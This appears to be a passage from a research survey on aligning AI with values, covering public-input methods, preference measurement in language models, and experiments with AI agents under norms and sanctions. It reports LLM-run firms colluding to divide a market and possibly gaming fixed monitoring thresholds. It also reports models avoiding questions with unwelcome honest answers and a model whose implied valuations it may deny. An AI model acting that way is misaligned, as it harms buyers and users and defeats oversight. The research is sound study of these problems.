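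He presents the principles as hypotheses, because AI agents may not respond to rules as people do. For example, an operator can copy or replace an agent, so the threat of a bad reputation may not work. He has set up MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that puts five of the principles into practice. The journal shows that developers can program such rules, but it doesn't yet show that the rules work. To test them, he proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules.

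In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) offers a longer checklist of sixteen institutional functions, based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Ruan says the checklist specifies which institutions a society of agents needs but does not predict that agents will comply. Ruan relies on cryptography and mechanism design for enforcement.

### Do these models replace utility theory?

To test whether a model replaces utility maximisation, we can remove its utilities and see whether it can still produce a decision. This is more useful than asking whether a utility function could fit the agent's behaviour, because a theorist can always write one that does, and by that test nothing could replace utility maximisation.

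Norm-augmented Markov games fail this test. The newcomer can infer a norm only because she knows what the farmer would have done without one. If the farmer is indifferent to apples, he would walk past them half the time without a norm, and seeing him do so three times should raise the norm's probability from 5% to only about 29%, not 95.5%. A poor model of people's preferences therefore leads to a poor model of their norms. Resource-rational contractualism needs utilities to calculate gains, although a system can apply a stored rule without them. Universalisation and team reasoning need payoffs to compare, and models of context-dependent preferences still rely on preferences.

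These models extend utility theory, so a designer who adopts one can keep much of economics, including its methods for predicting what people will do when a rule changes. They still count as thick models, because Edelman and colleagues object to rankings that contain nothing about reasons or social meaning, and a reward function with norms attached contains more than a ranking.

Actors in the theory of appropriateness can decide without utilities, so the theory could replace preferences rather than extend them. It is the best candidate for a replacement, but its supporters have yet to show that it predicts behaviour under new rules better than a utility model does.

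### The costs of extra structure

A model with more structure takes more computing. With 68 candidate norms there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. That is too many to compare, so Oldenburg and Tan's agents judged each norm separately. As a result, they often adopted overlapping norms, such as one for when a river is more than 30% dirty and another for when it is more than 40% dirty.

The evidence is also narrow. Tan Zhi-Xuan co-wrote the full-stack alignment proposal and the papers on norm-augmented Markov games and resource-rational contractualism, and several other people worked on two of the three. Supporters have so far tested these models mostly in small simulations or on cases they wrote themselves. They have not shown that a thick model guides an AI system better than a carefully written constitution does.

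The hardest problem to reduce is the power of whoever decides what counts as a value. Oldenburg and Tan's agents could learn only norms on the researchers' list. A designer who excludes "acquiring wealth" because it is only a way to get other things may be overruling a family for whom wealth means never having to beg again. Restrictions on what counts as a value can also conflict. In a society that accepted slavery, a system that admitted only norms with a basis in practice would have left out abolition, while one designed to look for improvements might have included it.

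Money can depend on these choices too. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI intermediaries could negotiate for large groups of customers and pay a gym for its members' lasting vitality instead of paying membership fees. The gym would then have a strong interest in how the intermediary defines vitality.

Edelman and colleagues can reply that every method involves such choices, including which preferences to discard when laundering them and what to put in a constitution. The restrictions in a thick model are at least explicit, so people can object to them. But the public may find a norm in formal logic harder to read than a sentence in a constitution, and objections do little good unless the people who maintain the list of values have to respond to them.

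## Trials that ask the public about values

Asking the public is one way to limit the power of whoever decides what counts as a value. In several recent trials, people described their values or opinions in their own words, and a language model helped collect or combine them.

### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for making choices that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough to talk properly. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns what they care about in the friendship.

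A values card describes a value as a short list of what a person pays attention to when choosing. The cards show whether two people who use the same word mean the same thing. For example, two people may both value honesty, but one pays attention to how strong her evidence is and the other to whether her words match her feelings.

They tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The others concerned a boy who refuses to do his homework and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The process took a median of 15 minutes:

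1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, it asks about a time when she lived by it, or about someone she admires, and what that person paid attention to.
2. The chatbot drafts a values card, which she can edit. The system merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person became wiser.
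4. If most of those who judge a story agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second and label it with the situation. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

Value B counts as "wiser" than value A in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by B no longer needs A in that situation, either because B clarifies what mattered about A or because B balances A with something else that matters.

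One participant began the abortion interview by writing that the girl would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant, was scared, and would have had an abortion. Under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should attend to situations where a user's beliefs guide her decisions, and to actions that fit those beliefs. Other participants favoured the value "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and conscience.

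In this interview, the participant accepted her card only for Christian users, because she thought that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. But the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone uses, and her published card omits her condition.

#### From arrows to a ranking

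To find the leading values for each situation, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that has many arrows pointing to it. Suppose participants judge A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A, so that two arrows point to A and one points to D. With PageRank's usual settings, B and C score 0.15 each, A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.405, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 = 0.494. D ranks first because its one arrow comes from A, which was itself judged wiser than two other values.

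Klingefjord and colleagues hope this method brings out expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they most often expressed was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more people's judgements, this value rose to the top by PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is weak evidence that the method finds expertise in general, because it is one case and participants expressed the value in only 22% of those 60 interviews.

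The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows.

Participants were also as likely to choose cards written for another question as cards written for their own question, at about 38% each. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values extend to new situations. It could also mean that some cards are general enough to fit almost any question, a criticism Klingefjord and colleagues make of AI constitutions.

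#### What the 89% figure measures

Klingefjord and colleagues describe their best-known result in three ways. According to the abstract, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. According to the main text, the question was narrower. Participants saw their value beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that they had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. According to an appendix, 89% endorsed the winning value ahead of their own.

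A participant may accept that her value lost fairly and still prefer it, as a losing candidate may accept an election result. The main text describes what the researchers asked in the most detail, so the safest reading is that 89% of participants accepted where their value stood relative to two others. The figure does not show that they had examined the other 82 values, or that people who took no part would accept the graph. Nor does it show that anyone would like a chatbot trained on the graph, because the researchers had not yet trained one.

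The researchers also asked two groups of 300 people to try Polis, a platform where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. People who had made the moral graph gave higher ratings than Polis users on every reported question about legitimacy. Three quarters of those who had made the graph said they had gained respect for other participants. Some of the difference may come from the interview itself, since people may like being asked about their lives and having their answers written down carefully.

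The stories are the weakest part of the design. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A simple check would be to give a second group equally persuasive stories in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If most readers also called those changes wise, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

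### Collective Constitutional AI

In the main trial of expressing values as text, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained an experimental model on those rules using Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system compares pairs of answers against written principles and developers train the model on those comparisons.

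Participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did.

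Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement protects the smaller group. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. If 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 86% support overall but scores 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group supports has the same overall support but scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included. The researchers chose that cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had written for its own models.

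About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model gave answers to opinion polls that were slightly less like those of Americans of any political leaning. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

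The trial therefore shows that a constitution written by the public can produce a usable model that behaves differently. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed the constitution, so the trial doesn't establish that it did. *C3AI* (2025) notes that it was still unclear how closely such models follow particular principles.

#### Vague principles and the comparison with law

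Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the public's statements are too vague to guide a model, the same objection Edelman and colleagues make to constitutions. One statement they quote from the Polis process, "The AI should be fun", does not settle whether a chatbot should add jokes to a eulogy. Voting may favour vague statements, because people who would disagree about a specific rule can all support a general one.

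The constitution also did not settle conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to make the trade-offs. They write that these choices need much more human input.

The best reply comes from law, which also relies on vague text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares an AI model to a judge. A judge starts with a statute and looks at how earlier courts applied it. Each case makes the rule more specific. For example, a statute that requires landlords to act "reasonably" gives little guidance about a broken boiler until courts have decided some cases about heating. When precedent supports several answers, the judge chooses between them using principles such as justice, then gives reasons that later judges can use.

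This is a good answer to the claim that vague text can't guide conduct, but it works only if there is some equivalent of the courts to interpret the text. When a judge misreads a statute, the losing side can appeal, other judges can criticise her reasons, and the legislature can change the wording. A chatbot's bad joke in a eulogy sets a precedent only if its developers record the case, decide what the principle required and apply that decision in future. Researchers have begun collecting such cases for AI. The trial asked the public about the text but not about how to interpret it, so it left out a part of the process that law depends on.

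### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher, which used people's opinions on public policy to write a statement that a whole group could support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

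Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule then combines these predictions to select the best draft. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

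Under the voting rule, called the Schulze method, near-copies of a draft cannot change the result by splitting its votes. Reward models trained by RLHF lack this property. An earlier version of the system instead combined predicted strengths of approval. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that this requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences and could reward participants who exaggerate.

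#### Measured agreement

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate, gave them some training, and offered them a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would do better than an experienced mediator.

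The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after people used the system. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first of three main samples. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. But the shift was similar when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general rather than from AI.

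Minorities kept some influence. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and in an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses. The system also does not check facts, so a group's statement may repeat a false belief that the group shares.

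Some critics think the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they disagree. This defence is reasonable, but it makes high approval harder to interpret, because five people who approve a statement about the voting age may agree on the policy or only on how to describe their dispute.

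### Generative social choice

Several statements may serve a divided group better than one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for writing a short list of statements that represents each body of opinion in proportion to its size. A language model predicts how well any statement would express a given person's view, and it writes new statements that many people would rate highly.

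With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method looks for the statement that a group of 20 would rate most highly, assigns it to them, and repeats the search with the other 80. If the model's predictions and searches were perfect, no 20 people would all rate their assigned statements below, say, "excellent" if there were another statement they would all rate "excellent" or higher.

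The researchers asked 100 Americans to write about abortion policy. The resulting list of five statements had three in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one from a person uncomfortable with abortion who wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating of the matches was as high as possible. Of the 100 people, 84 thought their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

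That number needs a baseline, because abortion is a familiar topic and the matching favours high ratings. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements from the same answers, 78 people gave those ratings. The largest group with the kind of complaint described above had five members under the new method and nine under the simpler one, both well short of 20. The new method did better, but most of its success seems to come from the language model's ability to summarise opinions.

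Real predictions contain errors, so the original guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a second paper called *Generative Social Choice*, proved a version that weakens gradually as the errors grow. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people in ten hold one view, that view gets nine tenths of the words, whereas a list with one statement for each side would make the two views look equally common. They tested their approach on existing drug reviews and a Polis discussion. They describe the earlier work as largely a proof of concept.

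### Use by companies and public bodies

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to shape AI, and the programme also supported the moral graph. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology industry.

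Public bodies have used simpler tools, which collect votes on statements rather than gather structured accounts of values. Boehmer and colleagues report that Taiwan and Australia have used Polis in national policymaking, and that the United Nations has used a similar platform, Remesh, in peacebuilding.

Ordinary consultation can also change an algorithm. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped to rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which now use ten factors. The process took 20 years. AI could speed up reading and summarising what people submit, but Tessler and colleagues think AI mediation needs more empirical, technical and theoretical work before it can reach its full potential.

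People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save work for the organisers, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save participants time. Residents would still need some way to correct the model, as with utilities inferred from behaviour.

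### Preferences at another level

People in all these trials supplied words, but comparisons or ratings still selected the result:

| Method | What people described | How the result was selected | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph elicitation | What they attend to when choosing | Votes on whether one value is wiser than another | No trained model |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Rules for a chatbot | Votes for and against each rule | One experimental model |
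| Habermas Machine | Opinions and criticisms | Predicted rankings, then people's own | Some participants' opinions |
| Generative social choice | Opinions on a policy | Predicted ratings | A summary of opinion |

Without the votes and predictions, the researchers would have had many texts and no way to choose among them. Preferences matter most in the Habermas Machine. When Tessler and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. If the model predicts a person's ranking badly, that person has less influence on what the group sees. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen to people who write in non-standard English, and suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

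These methods therefore still rely on preferences, but over values instead of outcomes, and they face the same difficulties. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of either. PageRank violates the theorem's independence condition, because arrows to and from a third value can change which of two others ranks higher. The small cycle in the moral graph is a cycle in majority judgments about which values are wiser.

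A judgement that one value is wiser than another in a given situation is narrower than an overall preference. The result also contains words that other people can examine. A hospital that receives the value "Informed Autonomy", with its list of what to attend to, can ask whether it suits a frightened teenager, which it could not ask about a score of 0.494.

Training can remove this advantage. Constitutional AI turns principles into comparisons between answers, and Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training on a moral graph in a similar way. The model then learns from preference data again, but the data come from judgements about a stated value, so anyone can check them against that value.

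These trials don't show whether the extra work produces better behaviour, because each used different people, questions and measures. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting three similar groups of people, collecting ordinary comparisons of answers from one, a constitution from another and a moral graph from the third, and training a model on each. Other people could then judge the models' answers to questions that none of the groups had discussed, without knowing which model wrote each one.

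## Experiments with AI agents under norms and sanctions

Public trials can help decide which values an AI system should have, but a court or market that admits AI agents must also predict how they will respond to its rules. Recent experiments test whether the utility models that economists apply to people also work for AI agents.

### How consistently language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. For each pair, the model had to choose the outcome it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

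They then fitted utilities with a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, then P = Φ(1), or about 84%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one lets answers about some outcomes be more erratic than answers about others.

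The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models than for smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The median person in the holiday questionnaire had cycles in 7% of sets, although the models' outcomes, such as a parrot and a right to own property, were probably easier to rank than holidays. Larger models also came closer to ranking gambles by expected utility.

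The fitted utilities matched the models' choices less closely when the models answered freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

Consistent choices can also be objectionable. The utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

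### How much depends on the question

Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options hides how much its choices depend on the order. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so it appears to be indifferent. A model that picks x 90% of the time when x comes first and 50% when it comes second appears to prefer x 70% of the time. The fitted utility therefore averages over both orders, and an institution that asks only once may get a different answer.

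In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the ones they chose. The order of the options strongly affected several models' choices, an effect the researchers removed statistically. More capable models again chose more consistently. But Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and others that compared models' stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

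When AI models could choose which question to answer, they tended to avoid those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only an estimated one time in seven. If a public agency let AI agents choose cases from a queue, people due to receive bad news might wait longest.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) looks at wording more directly by comparing models' answers to general questions with their choices in concrete versions of the same problem, some of which only reword or reframe the options. Wang and colleagues object that even the concrete versions are hypothetical and so do not show what a model would do when its choice has consequences.

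*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' numerical judgements of a described person's preferences also fail consistency checks. For example, if a model estimates that one flat is worth €900 a month to a tenant and another €800, it should also estimate that she would need €100 a month in compensation to accept the second flat instead of the first. These judgements are not about the model's own preferences, but many proposals for AI assistants rely on them.

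### When consistent choices count as preferences

Philosophers disagree about what else a system needs before it has preferences. Interpretationists hold that a system has desires if supposing that it has them and acts rationally explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to language models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that some versions of the view would give desires to a thermometer, so some philosophers add background conditions. Dispositionalists instead identify desires with tendencies to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which combine a language model with components such as memory and planning, have desires on every viable version of both views.

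Others think that desire involves pleasure, and therefore consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* replies that we can conceive of an agent that acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it.

Another objection, discussed in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), is that a system's words may not reflect any stable internal state. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence against this when they used a simple formula to predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity. The predictions were better for larger models. This shows that the model contains information about those utilities, but not that it uses the information to choose. The formula might also be detecting the model's representation of how good most people think an outcome is.

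Bergemann and colleagues' approach avoids much of this dispute but requires choices to be stable across different kinds of situation. The calculation about the court's filing fee, for example, assumed that utilities measured in one set of choices also applied to the tenant's decision to sue.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this step with seven language models. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting.

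The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each task, they compared an entry written for an outcome the model ranked high with one written for an outcome it ranked low. A panel of other language models judged the entries without being told which outcome each was written for.

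| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to their writing. A plea for effort did improve it, so the models had not already been doing their best, and the judges could evidently notice better writing. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, which would explain the lack of effect, but then they might treat any incentive that an institution announces only in a prompt the same way. Zhou and Ackerman also describe research by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

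A designer therefore cannot assume that utilities fitted to an AI agent's questionnaire answers will predict how it responds to a reward. It is safer to observe how the agent behaves under the rule.

### A market with fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Each model received past prices, quantities and profits and could keep notes, but could not message the other.

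To see why such firms might collude, suppose each product's price is 100 minus half its total quantity. One firm can make a unit of product A for 40 and a unit of B for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Prices are about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and stays out of the other market, prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800. Either could gain another 200 for one round by selling 20 units in its rival's market, but the rival might retaliate.

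In 2024 Lin and colleagues found that language models in a market like this one came close to complete division of the market in all ten reported runs where the firms' costs differed, although nobody had told them to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment under three conditions:

- **No governance.** The firms only pursued profit.
- **Written prohibition.** The prompt banned collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that someone might monitor the firms.
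- **Published rules with sanctions.** A program checked each round for signs of collusion and imposed penalties.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six configurations, three with the same model running both firms and three with a different model running each firm. Each configuration had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 per condition.

The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product's sales. Dominance is the sum of the squared market shares, and a value more than 80% above the competitive equilibrium counts as severe. In the example, dominance is 0.64² + 0.36² = 0.54 in the competitive equilibrium and 1 when the firms divide the market completely, which is 86% higher.

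| Result | No governance | Written prohibition | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If sanctions had no effect, all six means would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The prohibition gave no reliable improvement. It reduced the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but the mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

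### How the sanctions worked

The program used fixed numerical thresholds and no language model. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend the firm from the market, for example for five rounds. A firm could regain good standing by behaving well for several rounds. Before every decision, each firm saw its own status and its rival's.

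Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, give the theory. An institution changes an agent's payoff to

new payoff = original utility − sanction.

If the sanction is larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking the rule, breaking it never pays. When some violations escape notice, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead require that

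probability of enforcement × sanction ≥ gain from collusion.

In the example, dividing the market raises a firm's profit by 356 per round. If the program catches the firms half the time, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 has an expected cost of 315 (half of 630), so collusion is still profitable. A 75% fine has an expected cost of 675 (half of 1,350), which is more than the firm gains by colluding.

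Pierucci and colleagues use Crawford and Ostrom's grammar to class a ban in a prompt as a norm, because it lacks an "or else", meaning a stated penalty for breaking it. They doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents of the guilt and concern for reputation that help people follow norms, so they rely on formal penalties alone. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal, this approach changes the machine's surroundings rather than the machine itself.

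The threat of sanctions did not prevent most violations from the start. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it suspended firms 12 times. It took at least one such action in 81 of the 90 runs. The firms seem to have changed their behaviour after the penalties began.

### Did the fines change behaviour?

The experiment does not show that the fines themselves caused the change, because the notices also included advice to diversify across products and avoid lasting market division, along with a count of how many more good rounds the firm needed. Zhou and Ackerman found that direct instructions changed their models' work when promised outcomes did not, so the advice is a serious alternative explanation.

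The written prohibition was also an instruction, and it failed, but it was general and did not identify when a firm's current behaviour broke the rules. It also included an instruction for firms to maximise their own profit. A fourth condition with the same personal notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice.

Another problem is that the program looked for high specialisation and dominance, which also determined the collusion tier. The results therefore show that firms moved away from the penalised behaviour, but not that buyers were better off. Some specialisation is efficient, because each firm can make one product more cheaply, and a firm that diversifies to avoid a fine may waste resources. Profits fell under sanctions, but the fines account for part of that fall.

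Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They also set the fines after trial runs in the same market. Although they collected the final results separately, sanctions designed for an unfamiliar market might work less well at first. The three models were fast, inexpensive versions, so stronger models might obey the prohibition better or evade the program more skilfully.

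Other research on automated markets suggests that collusion can be harder to define than it was here. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. A program that checks market shares might not detect this. They also cite 2023 work by Abada and Lambin, who found that some apparent collusion by learning algorithms may happen because the algorithms explore too little, in which case more exploration might help more than a fine.

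### Learning a norm that nobody states

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested agents that, unlike the firms in the market, could not read the rules. They wanted to measure normative competence, the ability to learn from interaction which norms a community enforces and to follow them.

In their experiment, two agents running on GPT-5 nano discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, could improve its answers by reading their reasoning. But the experienced agents followed an arbitrary norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message broke the norm, they replied only "No response." The researchers made up 48 such norms so that a model could not recall them from its training. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part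 more often as the 50 questions went on.

Newcomers with only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when they ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Their accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%.

The researchers then added a separate component that edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs:

| Component | How it edits a message |
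|---|---|
| Direct edit | Makes it resemble the experienced agents' past messages |
| Infer and edit | States the norm in words, then applies it |
| Theory of mind | Estimates what each experienced agent believes the norm is, then applies a combined guess |
| Contrastive | Compares accepted messages with the newcomer's rejected ones to find the norm, then applies it |

These components helped, but unevenly. Direct editing worked best, with the newcomer following the norm 61% of the time on average. Averaged over the designs, the newcomer followed the norm 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 nano. Norms that required adding a symbol or fixed phrase were the easiest to follow, at 61%, compared with 32% for norms about the whole message, such as its length, and 17% for norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times.

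Some of the improvement may have come from the prompts for three of the components, which included a hint that there was a norm to find. The newcomer's own instructions never mentioned norms. Giving the memory-only newcomer the same hint would show how much the extra components add. The contrastive component was at a disadvantage because its editing prompt banned special characters, while many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji.

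### Copying habits as well as norms

In a harder version of the experiment, the experienced agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. When the norm was to include a lightning bolt, one component also treated a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required in every message. Newcomers that followed the norm more often also tended to copy more habits. The theory-of-mind and contrastive components, which use the newcomer's rejected messages, copied fewer habits but still copied some.

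The researchers then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the experienced agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly every case, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model for this task. A competent newcomer would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Wynn and colleagues contrast the agents with young children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

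A newcomer could tell norms from habits by leaving out one feature at a time and checking whether the other agents still respond. If they still share their reasoning after a message without a star, the star is not a norm. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated newcomers, which also adopted many false norms, could have used the same test.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not explain the gap. Their evidence is limited, because most of the models were small and they tested Claude Sonnet only without an added component. Moving from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 31-billion-parameter one nearly doubled the rate of norm-following. A current frontier model with a good component might do much better, although the added copying suggests that better imitation alone would not solve the problem.

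The norms were also deliberately pointless, so the agents could not use a norm's purpose to identify it, as people often do. A new clerk who sees a judge step aside from her brother's case and write with a green pen can guess which the court requires, because only stepping aside affects whether the trial is fair. An AI agent might therefore find a court's main norms easier to learn than the norms in this experiment, but local customs without an obvious purpose would remain difficult.

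### Visible violations and unwritten norms

In the debate experiment, the experienced agents ran on GPT-5 nano and complied with the norm because the researchers had told them what it was. When the same model had to discover norms for a newcomer, the newcomer complied only about a third of the time. Stating a rule therefore helps a great deal when agents give up almost nothing by following it. In the Cournot market, where collusion was profitable, stating the rule had little effect until the researchers added monitoring, personal notices and fines.

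The sanctions also carried different amounts of information. A fined firm learned that it had broken a rule and how to recover, while a newcomer that received "No response." learned only that something was wrong. Human communities often sanction this second way, by avoiding or ignoring someone who has broken a norm. An institution that admits AI agents could ask its members to give a reason when they refuse to deal with an agent. Researchers could test this by having the experienced agents name the norm in some of their refusals.

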